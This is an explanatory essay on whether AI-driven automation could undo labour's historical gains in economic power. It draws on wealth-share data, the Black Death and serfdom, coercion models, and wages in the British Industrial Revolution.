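# Whether advanced AI could reverse the shift of economic power from elites to labour

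## What economic power is and how far it has moved towards labour

Economic power is the ability to decide how a society uses its resources and who receives what it produces. For most of recorded history, people who owned land or ruled states held most of it. Over the past few centuries, and fastest between about 1914 and 1980, people who worked for a living gained a good deal of it in many industrial countries. Their pay rose, they won the vote, governments insured them against sickness and old age, and many became homeowners.

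Historians and economists attribute the shift of economic power towards labour to various combinations of scarce labour, factory work, fear of revolution, mass war and economic depression. Most of these explanations describe a time when elites needed everyone else to work, serve in the military or just stay peaceful. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most human work would reduce that need, and might therefore undo labour's gains. To judge how seriously to take this possibility, we need to know what those gains were, and the historical record is more complicated than this summary suggests.

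### Labour, capital and bargaining power

Suppose a bakery has £100,000 a year left after paying for flour and fuel. It pays £70,000 to its bakers and shop assistants, and the owner keeps £30,000. Labour means both paid human work, physical or mental, and the people who live mainly by it, such as the bakers and assistants. Capital means things other than human work that produce income, such as the bakery's shop, ovens and van, or software and data centres. The labour share is the part of income paid for work, here 70%, and the capital share is the rest. Economists usually calculate both for a whole country, where they are harder to separate. If the bakery's owner also bakes, for example, some of the £30,000 is really pay, and statisticians have to guess how much.

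A baker's outside option is what she would get if she refused her employer's terms or quit, perhaps a job in the next town at slightly lower pay. Her bargaining power is her ability to get better terms because her employer would lose something if she refused. If she walks out on a Friday night and nobody else can run the ovens, the owner loses Saturday's sales. If ten trained bakers are ready to replace her, he loses very little, so she has little power to get a raise.

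The word "elite" is better kept for the small group that owns most land or capital, or controls the state. The owner of one bakery hardly belongs to that group. A clearer example is a family that owns the whole high street and the flour mill and has a cousin running the council.

Economic power in this sense can be measured through incomes, ownership and politics, and these measures may not change together. For example, if bakers save up and buy the shop where they work, the distribution of wealth changes but the labour share stays at 70%. Influence over decisions is harder to measure than money. The usual proxies are the franchise (the right to vote, and the part of the population that has it), the occupations of members of parliament, and the sources of political donations.

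### Who owned the wealth

Wealth has the best long record, because states taxed inheritances and officials recorded what people left when they died. French registers go back to a tax of 1791, and British ones to 1895, the year after Parliament created a single Estate Duty. To estimate the wealth of the living, researchers weight each estate by the inverse of the death rate for people of that age and sex. In Britain in 1968, the estate of a man who died under 25 represented about 1,100 living men, while that of a man who died at 85 or over represented fewer than four.

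*Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli, 2018) uses these records and finds that the richest 1% of British adults owned around 70% of personal wealth before the First World War and between 16% and 20% by about 1980. Over the same period, the share owned by the richest 0.1% fell from at least a third to about 7%, and then both shares stopped falling.

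France followed a similar path from a slightly lower peak. *Accounting for Wealth Inequality Dynamics* (Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and Piketty, 2016) puts the richest tenth's share of wealth at 80 to 90% through the nineteenth century and up to 1914, rising slightly over that period. The share fell to just over 50% in the early 1980s and was about 55% in 2014. The top 1% accounts for all of the decline.

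This wealth went to only part of labour. In France it went to the 40% of people just below the richest tenth, whose share of wealth rose from a little over 10% on the eve of the First World War to nearly 40% in 2014. The poorer half of the French population never owned as much as 10%, and in 2014 it owned about 5%. In Sweden the first people to gain were even better off. Roine and Waldenström (2009) found that from the First World War until about 1950 the richest 1% lost part of their share to high earners in the rest of the top tenth, and that the top tenth as a whole lost share to everyone else only after that.

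The concentration of wealth also diverged between countries after 1980. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, found that the top 1% held 20 to 30% of wealth in six Western countries in the 1970s. European shares have stayed near that level since, while the American share has climbed to almost 40%. Shares for 2024 in the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* range from 14% in the Netherlands through 22% in Italy to 30% in Poland. Norway's share is 23%, even though its incomes are among the most equal in the world.

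### Who could vote, and who decided

The vote spread on a different timetable. Britain gave the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In 1918 it extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to about 21 million, and women gained the vote on equal terms in 1928. Sweden gave the vote to nearly all men in 1909, and women first voted in a national election there in 1921. Most American states had dropped property requirements for white men by the 1850s. American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920, but many Black citizens in the South could not vote in practice until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

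French men gained the vote in 1848 (women gained it in 1944), but the concentration of wealth in France did not fall at all between 1848 and 1914. Elections under Napoleon III decided little, which explains some of the delay, but the Third Republic held genuine elections from 1870. A broad franchise evidently does not level wealth by itself, or at least not within a generation or two.

The right to vote does not give everyone an equal say. The World Inequality Lab's *Political Cleavages* reports that the share of legislators who came from manual jobs has always been low in France, Britain and the United States, and has fallen further in recent decades. Measured by that share, labour's influence peaked some time ago, at a low level. In France and South Korea, the richest tenth supply more than half of political donations.

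### What work earned

The labour share barely moved in three of the four countries while the fortunes at the top shrank. The table compares the two measures. The wealth figures for Britain and the comparison of early American and British wealth are from Alvaredo and colleagues, the wealth figures for France are from Garbinti and colleagues, and all other figures are from Waldenström.

| Country | Top 1% share of wealth before 1914 | Around 1980 | Most recent in these series | Labour share over the twentieth century |
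|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 70% | 16–20% | slightly above 1980 (2013) | about 80%, nearly flat |
| France | 55–60% | 15% | about 25% (early 2010s) | about 85%, nearly flat |
| Sweden | 50–70% | about 20% | about 20% (2012) | from about 60% to 80% |
| United States | lower than Britain's | 20–30% | almost 40% (2010s) | about 80%, nearly flat |

Some of the rise in labour's share of income may have come in the nineteenth century, before wealth became more evenly distributed. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, commenting on Thomas Piketty's work, points out that capital's share of income in Britain and France is still far below its 1860 level.

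Pay can rise enormously while labour's share of income stays flat, because total income grows. The World Inequality Lab estimates that average income per person in the world rose about sixteenfold between 1800 and 2025. But in most of these countries, workers as a group did not take a larger share of national income from owners as a group during the twentieth century, though who the owners were did change. Garbinti and colleagues likewise find that the whole long-run fall in French income inequality came from capital and the income it yields, while the best-paid tenth of earners took 25 to 30% of all pay throughout the period from 1900 to 2014.

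Sweden is the exception among the four countries. Germany and Spain resemble it, and in both the capital share fell from about 30% in the first half of the twentieth century to 20% after the Second World War.

### Why the figures are in dispute

British estate statistics for 2005–06 covered only 273,043 estates in a year when 577,113 adults died, so researchers had to estimate the rest. Most of the people left out owned little, but some of the missing wealth belonged to the rich. Before the First World War, 15 to 20% of the capital that passed through family trusts at a death was missing from the British returns, against 4 to 7% in the later 1920s, so the true starting point may have been even higher than 70%. In Waldenström's calculations, adding money hidden in tax havens raises the recent top 1% share in Sweden from 18–22% to 22–26%, and has a slightly larger effect in Spain. Where records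 are lacking altogether, some entries in the World Inequality Database, the most widely used collection, are based on data from other years or other countries, according to Our World in Data's *Wealth share of the richest* (2026).

Pensions matter more than any of this. The right to a future state pension is worth a great deal to its holder, but it does not appear in ordinary wealth statistics. Counting such rights cuts the top 1%'s recent share of wealth by about half, from 20% to 10% in Sweden and from 35% to 20% in the United States. Alvaredo and colleagues deliberately leave pension rights out. They argue that wealth is interesting partly because it "conveys power", and that a person has little or no control over a pension fund, let alone a state scheme. Leaving pensions out seems right for measuring power, but wrong for measuring who will be comfortable in old age. A retired bus driver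 with a good pension is far better off than her grandmother was, but she cannot sell the pension, borrow against it or use it to buy a newspaper company.

Economists also disagree about how much wealth existed before 1914, partly because they value land and houses differently. The World Inequality Lab puts national wealth in both France and Britain at more than seven years' national income at the start of the twentieth century. Waldenström prefers Jakob Madsen's revised British figure of about four and a half years for private wealth. Madsen found that the older series, by Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, included the wealth of southern Ireland without its income and counted some government securities twice. For Germany, newer estimates based on tax assessments give farmland a lower value than the old ones did. These corrections barely change the shares of the top 1%, but they mean there was less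 wealth in 1913 for the world wars to destroy.

Adding pensions and offshore money to the definition of wealth does not eliminate the long fall. The fall is about as well established as anything in economic history, but its cause is less certain.

### Catastrophe or home ownership

Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world at Stanford, argues that large falls in the inequality of income or wealth have only ever come from mass war, violent revolution, the collapse of states, or plague. It is "almost universally true", he said in Stanford News' *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, that redistributing wealth has required violence. Plague kills workers but leaves fields and buildings standing, so the survivors' labour becomes scarce and wages rise. When a state collapses, everyone suffers, but the rich have more to lose. Modern wars brought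 heavy taxes on high incomes, and revolutionaries confiscated property. According to Scheidel, inequality tends to return gradually once the shock passes.

Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017) contains many cases in which catastrophe reduced inequality. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, complains that the book spends too little time on cases that do not fit this pattern. Inequality fell sharply in Portugal during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the fighting, and Scheidel leaves the reasons open. Several Latin American countries became more equal for a while in the 1950s and 1960s with no recent catastrophe to explain it. A reviewer in *Inference* adds the Greek city-states, some of which kept farms small and imposed expensive public duties on the rich, though no one has a wealth series for ancient Greece comparable to the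 French one.

Scheidel's position is also more moderate than the headline version. In an interview reported in Eaton's *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (2017), he said that democracy, trade unions and social legislation "interacted with these violent shocks". This claim is more plausible but much harder to test, because almost any twentieth-century reform took place close enough to a war or revolution to be said to have interacted with it.

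Daniel Waldenström, an economist in Stockholm, thinks wealth became more equal mainly because ordinary people built up new wealth. He accepts that wars and taxes cut down large fortunes, but thinks the effect was small by comparison. Around 1900, wealth consisted mostly of farmland and businesses, which the rich owned. In the early twentieth century, political reform, schooling and better labour rights raised earnings, which let people take out mortgages and save for retirement. Since 1950, the share of private wealth held as housing and funded pensions has risen from about 25% to about 75%, and ordinary people own much of both.

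Timing may help distinguish these accounts. In Britain the top 1% share of estates fell by 48.7 percentage points between 1914 and 1979, and only 10.5 of those points fell in the war years. This counts against Scheidel's account less than it might seem to, because a tax introduced in wartime can keep reducing fortunes for decades of peace.

A better test is whether the rich became poorer in absolute terms or other people's wealth merely grew faster. The British data fit Waldenström's account poorly. Alvaredo and colleagues estimate that average wealth per adult, after inflation, was little higher in 1980 than in 1920. If the average stood still while the share of the top 1% fell by more than half, the average fortune in that group must have lost more than half its real value. Average wealth then tripled by the start of the twenty-first century, partly because house prices rose and more people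 owned homes, but by that time the levelling had ended. The British series leaves out pensions. Including them would support Waldenström somewhat, though he dates the rapid growth of funded pensions in Britain to the late 1970s and after.

In France, total wealth fell from about seven years' national income to less than two between 1914 and 1945. The middle of the distribution increased its share only because it lost less than the rich did. The top 1% share halved over the same period, to 30%. It halved again after 1945, but Garbinti and colleagues find that the middle was now building up wealth of its own. Scheidel's account is therefore the better fit for the first half of the French decline, and Waldenström's for much of the second.

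Waldenström's strongest evidence is Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars and became more equal on much the same schedule as its neighbours. (Spain was also neutral, but its civil war makes it a weaker test.) A defender of Scheidel could reply that neutral governments also armed, raised taxes and worried about revolution. The Swedish case can't settle the matter, because nobody can observe whether Swedish workers would have had the same wages, mortgages and favourable legislation if Europe had stayed at peace.

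The disagreement matters for AI because the two accounts make equality depend on different things. If Scheidel is right, levelling is a rare accident and inequality rises by default, with or without new technology. In the 2017 interview, he warned that automation could widen inequality further by eliminating jobs, and that ethnic and religious diversity could do so by weakening support for redistribution. If Waldenström is right, ordinary people built wealth by buying assets, mostly out of their earnings, so a technology that cut those earnings would also cut their main source of new wealth.

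### The argument about AI

The argument that AI would reverse the shift has three steps.

1. AI replaces work. Machines come to do most of the tasks for which employers now pay people. At the limit lies full automation, a state in which machines can do every task of economic value at least as well and as cheaply as people.
2. Work loses value. No employer will pay a person much more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.
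3. People lose power. Those who live by work can no longer obtain better terms by refusing it, from employers or from governments.

Suppose the owner of the bakery installs a system that runs the ovens overnight. The baker can still walk out on Friday, but this gives her less bargaining power because the bakery will still have bread to sell on Saturday. Her option of working at the bakery in the next town also weakens once that bakery buys the system.

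The second step combines the claim that labour's share of income would fall with the claim that wages would fall, and people often confuse the two. Labour's share could fall while wages rise. If the automated bakery earned 300,000 pounds instead of 100,000 and paid 30% of it to its staff, labour's share would have fallen from 70% to 30%, but the wage bill would have risen from 70,000 to 90,000 pounds. Wages would fall only under further conditions. The third step is a claim about politics and needs its own argument, since pensioners do little paid work and governments still compete for their votes.

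## Labour scarcity and forced labour after the Black Death

The Black Death is the best-known case of workers gaining power because they were scarce. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that the plague killed 30 to 50% of the people in Europe and the Middle East in the five years after October 1347. It left land and buildings unharmed, as in Scheidel's account of how plague reduces inequality.

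If ten of the twenty workers on a hundred-hectare estate die, each survivor has twice as much land to work, and the lord loses more of the harvest whenever one of them leaves. Lords should therefore bid against each other for workers, and wages should rise.

Labour scarcity should also weaken serfdom. Serfs were peasants who were legally tied to a lord's estate and owed the lord unpaid work, goods or money in return for a plot of land. Once other estates have empty farms to fill, a serf who runs away can expect one of them to take him in, so a lord who wants to keep his serfs has to demand less of them.

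This account holds fairly well for some workers in England, but not for eastern Europe, where serfdom became harsher while it was dying out in the west.

### English wages and the Statute of Labourers

In the early fourteenth century England had more people than work. Bailey's *The regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England* cites an estimate that a third of the population lived in poverty. An unskilled labourer needed at least 180 days of paid work a year to buy the bare necessities for a family of four, and many could not find that much. Serfdom was not the main obstacle, since the compulsory labour of serfs made up only about 10% of productive work, against about 30% for hired labour and 60% for families working for themselves.

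Plague reached England in 1348 and killed about half the population. Survivors' wages bought less at first. According to Jedwab and colleagues, building workers' real wages fell by about 20% over two years because prices jumped and there was little construction. Farm wages probably recovered sooner. Real wages then climbed steeply towards 1400, and Bailey dates their peak to the early fifteenth century.

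The English government tried to stop the labour shortage from raising wages with the Ordinance of Labourers in 1349 and the Statute of Labourers in 1351. These laws capped wages at pre-plague levels, required able-bodied people to accept work and restricted their movement. They also let employers bring back servants who had left.

Bailey studied the records of 1,445 sessions of manorial courts, which lords held on their estates, at six manors between 1274 and 1422. He found almost no regulation of hired labour before the plague, which counts against historians' earlier view that the government had simply copied its labour laws from village rules. One common rule barred people from gathering leftover grain if they could earn a penny a day and food by reaping, and some historians had misread it as a maximum wage for reapers. The timing suggests that employers had little need of a wage cap while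 labour was plentiful.

The wage cap held down money wages in the 1350s, when royal justices enforced it vigorously, but became less effective afterwards. Lords' own courts did little to enforce it. Bailey found attempts to apply the new law at only two of the manors he studied. In 1353, the court at Walsham in Suffolk fined eleven people who had refused to reap for the lord and had reaped for others instead, then excused them all in return for a promise of good behaviour. The lord would need reapers again the following August, and his neighbours were evidently willing to hire them.

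### Which English workers gained

The usual wage figures are for day labourers on farms and building sites. In *The Commercialization of Labour Markets*, Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2025) instead studied the staff of lords' own farms, such as ploughmen, carters and dairymaids, who received part of their pay in grain. They used 433 estate accounts from around 1300 and 85 from around 1400 to calculate each job's weekly pay, counting the grain at its market price.

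Most year-round workers had gained little by 1400. Carters, ploughmen and shepherds earned about 5.5 to 6 pence a week in 1300 and only modestly more a century later. Dairymaids earned slightly less than before, and young farmhands still earned 3.5 pence. In 1396–97 a boy who helped a shepherd in Yorkshire got grain worth about 1.5 pence a week, less than a boy guarding cows and geese in County Durham had got in 1302–03.

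Harvest workers did far better. Their cash pay rose from 3 pence a week to 12, but they no longer received grain, so their total pay roughly doubled. On average they worked at this rate for only about seven weeks a year, but in those weeks a lord who was short of workers could lose his crop.

Custom limited the pay of permanent staff. Lords rarely changed the amount of grain they gave these workers, and they could offset a rise in cash wages by giving worse grain. After the plague, Ramsey Abbey paid many of its workers more money but replaced some of their wheat with peas, which cancelled out the gain.

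Some of these workers may have preferred security to higher pay. A fixed quantity of grain protected a family when bread prices jumped, and day labourers could not count on work every day. The figures may also understate what ploughmen gained. By 1400 clerks often listed farm staff by name and described them simply as "servants". This group, which probably included ploughmen, got large pay rises. Claridge and colleagues suggest that the use of names may reflect individual bargaining. Ploughmen in the Thames Basin, within reach of London, gained much more than those in the north.

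### Why serfdom hardened in the east

Other countries fit the simple account less well. In Spain, real wages fell until the end of the fourteenth century. One explanation, which Jedwab and colleagues report, is that Spain already had few people for its land, so losing more disrupted farming and trade without relieving overcrowding.

Eastern Europe is the bigger problem for the idea that labour scarcity gives workers more power. Estonian peasants lost the right to own land and to move freely during the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, many lords began demanding more forced labour around 1500, and they demanded still more after the Thirty Years War ended in 1648. Bohemian villagers owed this labour until the revolutions of 1848. Historians call this development the second serfdom.

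These dates make the Black Death itself an unlikely direct cause. In Bohemia the new burdens came a century and a half later, and historians are not sure that the Black Death ever reached Estonia. But later wars and plagues also left eastern lords short of workers, so the question remains why a labour shortage leads to freedom in some places and forced labour in others.

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, describe three answers that dominated the debate. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a shortage of workers makes forced labour more attractive to landowners. When land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers are expensive, so landowners who can force people to work have a strong reason to do so. His main example was seventeenth-century Russia, where conquest had added much land but few peasants to farm it. He also pointed to slavery in thinly populated parts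 of the Americas.

Michael Postan, a historian of medieval England, had argued the opposite, that scarce labour weakened lords' power over serfs. In the crowded thirteenth century, English serfs had nowhere better to go, so lords could demand more of them. After the plague, serfs could take over vacant farms or find work in towns, and lords had to make concessions. Douglass North and Robert Thomas extended this argument to western Europe. Some evidence from eastern Europe also supports it. The historian Marian Małowist found that lords there had offered peasants better terms in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries because peasants were so scarce.

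In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner rejected both explanations. He argued that population could not have decided the outcome, because it had fallen across the continent while serfdom declined in some places and intensified in others. He thought the outcome depended on class struggle, or how well peasants and lords could organise and fight. Many later historians agreed that local politics was decisive, but they gave a different account for each country.

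Brenner's criticism refutes any claim that labour scarcity always has the same effect. But scarcity could still have two opposing effects, with one stronger in the west and the other stronger in the east.

### A model of force and scarcity

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models this possibility mathematically. Labour coercion is the use or threat of force to make people accept work they would otherwise refuse. The simplest version of the model has one employer, here a lord, and one worker.

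1. The lord decides how much force to prepare, for example by hiring guards. The amount of force is *g*, and each extra unit costs more than the one before.
2. He offers the worker a wage if the crop succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets an outside option worth *ū*, minus the harm the lord does before the worker escapes. Refusing is therefore worth *ū* − *g*.
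4. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. More effort makes the crop more likely to succeed.

The lord only has to make accepting as good as refusing. Each extra unit of force therefore lets him cut the wage for a successful crop by one unit. He pays that wage only when the crop succeeds, so force saves him more when success is likely. If the crop succeeds nine times in ten, enough force to cut the wage by a penny saves him nine-tenths of a penny on average. If it succeeds half the time, the saving is half a penny. Hard work makes success more likely, so a lord who wants it will use more force.

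It follows that the lord uses more force when the price of grain rises, because the worker's effort is worth more to him. He uses less when the worker's outside option improves, even though tempting wages in town might seem a reason to hire more guards. A better outside option makes hard work more expensive to obtain, so the lord settles for less of it, and force then saves him less.

The model also implies that a forced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer uses more force. In a free labour market, workers usually do better at more productive firms.

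When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. Free employers, such as workshops in towns, are also short of workers and raise their wages. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that lords use more force if scarcity directly increases *Px* − *ũ*, and less if it directly reduces this difference, where *P* is the price of grain, *x* is the size of a successful crop and *ũ* is the wage that free employers pay.

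Suppose a successful crop is 10 sacks. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Price per sack | Value of the crop (*Px*) | Free wage (*ũ*) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 2 pence | 20 pence | 8 pence | 12 pence |
| Afterwards, near growing towns | 2.2 pence | 22 pence | 14 pence | 8 pence |
| Afterwards, with grain exports and few towns | 3 pence | 30 pence | 10 pence | 20 pence |

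Near the towns, the difference falls from 12 pence to 8, so lords use less force. The worker gains 6 pence from the higher free wage and also benefits from the reduced force. In the exporting region, the difference rises to 20 pence, so lords use more force. Free wages rise there too, by 2 pence, but a serf is worse off if the harm from the extra force outweighs that gain.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think something like this explains why western and eastern Europe diverged. Western serfs could escape to cities. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western Europe was buying large amounts of eastern grain, which kept grain prices high.

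The model allows for a chance, *γ*, that a runaway ends up with another lord who uses force rather than with a free employer. A serf's outside option is then the free wage minus *γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the average amount of force in use. When *γ* is one half, an extra penny's worth of force on every estate lowers every serf's outside option by a penny. Each lord's guards therefore also help other lords, by making it less worthwhile for their serfs to run away.

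The model takes the cost of force as given, but that cost depends on who controls the courts and the army, which is the part of the story that interested Brenner most. Anything that lowers the cost, from a law against leaving to automated policing, leads employers to use more force. The model also assumes that lords do not compete for each other's workers. This was reasonable in Bohemia, where the state banned such competition, but much less so in England at harvest time.

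### Evidence from Estonia and Bohemia

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, tested Domar's claim using three plagues in Estonia, in 1601–06, 1657 and 1710–12. The last killed an estimated 57% of the population. Estonia suits such a test because written contracts recorded how many days of work each serf household owed its lord, and because neighbouring manors suffered very different losses. Raster found that earlier records of farming, labour demands, roads and soil did not predict which manors within a county would suffer most in 1710–12, so comparing manors is close to an experiment.

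He measured forced labour in days per week for each *haken*, a unit of about six hectares of suitable land. The average in 1732 was about 27 days. A typical household held half a haken or less, so it owed up to about 14 days a week. It could meet this by sending several people or hiring landless serfs.

Manors that lost more people demanded more work after all three plagues, but the size of the effect varied. After the plague of 1710–12, a manor whose population loss was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results are spread) above the average demanded about 2 extra days of work per haken. After the two earlier plagues, the equivalent increase was well under one day. Raster's second estimate for 1710–12, which uses recorded deaths to isolate the population loss caused by plague, is higher, at about 5 days, but has a wide margin of error. Scarcity did lead to more forced labour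 in Estonia, though it explains only a small part of the difference between manors.

Raster's explanation is that Estonian serfs had nowhere to go. The landowners were a small German-speaking elite who controlled access to the towns and returned each other's runaways, and Estonian serfs were easy to recognise by their language. This is plausible, but his main results do not compare serfs who could leave more easily with those who could not, so the explanation rests more on historical evidence than on his statistics.

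Klein and Ogilvie looked for an effect of towns using a 1757 tax register that covers 11,349 Bohemian villages, all under the same laws. For each village, they compared forced labour with land per household, a measure of how scarce workers were, and allowed for differences between estates. The average village, with 13 or 14 households, owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week.

Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. In three-quarters of the villages, 10% more land per household went with about 2 to 3.4% more forced labour. When the work of the serfs' horses and oxen is included, the increase is 5 to 10% in nearly all villages. The effect weakened where workers were very scarce, probably because families needed most of their labour to feed themselves. Klein and Ogilvie found no sign that being near a town reduced forced labour. Serfs needed their lord's permission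 to move, even to a town on his own estate, and lords and the state punished those who left without it.

The Bohemian result may have a simpler explanation. Serfs owed labour as rent for their land, so households with bigger farms may just have owed more. They probably also owned more animals, which would explain why the effect is larger when animals are counted. Raster's evidence is less open to this objection, because he measured labour per unit of land and the shortage of workers came from disease. The Bohemian study is more useful for showing that towns were little help to people who could not legally move there.

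Conditions other than scarcity also encourage force. Earlier research by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that European colonisers were more likely to set up forced labour in densely populated places. One possible reason is that a system for controlling people costs less per head when there are many people to control.

### What scarcity can and cannot do for workers

Workers who are valuable to an employer have power only if they can leave and rulers cannot stop them. English harvest workers could leave despite a law meant to keep them in place, but Estonian serfs could not, and the labour shortage made their lords more demanding. Even in Britain, employers could still take workers to court for leaving a job in the nineteenth century, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman suggesting that they did so more often when demand for labour was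 high.

The argument about AI is that labour would become unnecessary rather than scarce. A lord with machines to bring in his harvest would have little reason to chase runaway workers, so a collapse in the value of labour would remove much of the motive for forcing people to work. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, even a worker who faces no force gets only their outside option, meaning what they could get elsewhere, and this falls when other employers buy the same machines.

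## How industrial machinery lowered and then raised the value of labour

Machines made some British workers unnecessary two centuries ago, which is a loose precedent for the argument about AI. By the usual estimates, most workers gained little from industrialisation between about 1780 and 1840, and some lost their livelihoods. Wages then rose at least as fast as output for the rest of the nineteenth century, and by 1912 coal miners could bring much of the country to a halt by striking. Pessimists about AI tend to cite the period before 1840, while optimists cite the decades after it.

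### How automation can raise or lower wages

A machine usually takes over some of the tasks in a job rather than the whole job. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) bases its account of automation on this fact. Suppose the bakery with £100,000 of income and a £70,000 wage bill buys a machine that mixes and shapes dough. The machine has a displacement effect, meaning that the staff do fewer of the tasks and their share of the income falls from 70% to 60%.

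The machine also makes bread cheaper, so the bakery sells more and needs more labour to bake, serve and deliver it. This is the productivity effect. If income rises to £110,000, the same staff receive £66,000, which is still less than the £70,000 they received before. Income has to reach nearly £117,000 for them to receive £70,000 again.

The bakery might then start making wedding cakes to order, which the machine cannot do. New tasks like this bring people back into production, which is known as the reinstatement effect. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, they always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour.

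Across a whole economy, the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. Automation lowers the average wage when it cuts labour's share by a larger proportion than it raises output per worker.

The same two economists worked out how good a machine must be in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018). In their simplest model, the amount of capital is fixed and people do a fraction *s* of all tasks. When machines take over a few more tasks, wages rise only if

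ln(*h*/*m*) > 1/*s*

where *h* is the cost of having a person do one of those tasks, *m* is the cost of using a machine, and ln is the natural logarithm. If people do 70% of tasks, the machine has to do the work for less than about a quarter of what a person costs. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person therefore lowers wages. The outlook improves if investors respond by building more capital, because the remaining human work then becomes more valuable, but that takes time.

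### Spinners and weavers

Mechanisation both harmed and helped cotton workers within one lifetime. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. The machines displaced hand spinners, but cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving at home, and many spinners became weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses this episode as an example of automation in one trade raising demand for work in the next.

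The boom ended, and handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

The power loom caused only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, though it usually gets the blame. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. In 1820, factories employed about 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 people still worked at handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so a great many people had taken it up when pay was good, and their pay would probably have fallen a long way without any machine. The power loom then ended any chance that it would recover. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

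Few weavers could find better work. Some disliked factory discipline, but there were not enough jobs for them in the cotton factories until the factories expanded in the 1820s.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was the likely reason, since Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief and heard a good deal about it.

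### The Engels' pause

Historians disagree about how far other workers shared the weavers' experience. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English industrial workers. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

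Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New techniques made workers more productive but required new mills, machines and houses, and employers could rarely use extra workers instead. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour, was about 0.2. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners took most of the gains. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the mid-nineteenth.

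Owners also did nearly all the saving, so higher profits led to more investment, which rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. Eventually enough capital had accumulated that wages began to rise with output. This mechanism depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, because with an elasticity above 1, more capital would have raised the capital share further.

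*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) attributes the pause in wage growth to rapid population growth instead. Allen's model partly supports this, because the pause disappears when he runs it without population growth. But Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population cannot be the whole explanation.

A more basic objection concerns the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 39%, not 46%. He also points out that there are two ways to adjust wages for prices. A cotton worker's standard of living depends on the prices of what she buys, such as bread, while the labour share depends on the prices of what workers produce, including exported cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. The formula *w* = *s* × *y* works only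 if wages are adjusted using the prices of what workers produce.

The table shows Crafts's estimates alongside Allen's original figures for the labour share. The first three columns of figures are indexes, with 1770 as 100.

| Year | Output per worker | Pay in terms of what workers bought | Pay in terms of what workers produced | Labour share (Crafts) | Labour share (Allen, 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
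| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61% | 57% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 56% | 56% |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 61% | 50% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60% | 44% |

On Crafts's figures, the labour share was about the same in 1860 as in 1770. Profits rose from 17% to 31% of national income, but the increase came out of landowners' rents, which fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts is probably right, since Allen's own later estimates, from contemporary tables of what each social class earned, put the labour share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

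There is better evidence for a separate claim, that living standards grew slowly. In a 1998 paper quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Charles Feinstein allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Other historians are more optimistic. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. Real wages rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840 on their figures, and by 46.5% on Gregory Clark's. But people with year-round jobs may have done better than most, and Allen argues that Clark's price index is faulty and that even Clark's wages stop rising for a time. If Feinstein is roughly right about living standards and Crafts about shares, British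 workers' living standards barely rose for two generations, but their share of national income did not fall.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern England earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which means beating grain out of its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine threatened that income because it raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and unrest spread across 45 counties in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. There were more than 3,000 incidents, including arson and attacks on officials, before the army restored order. The riots may have helped to persuade Parliament to widen the franchise in 1832.

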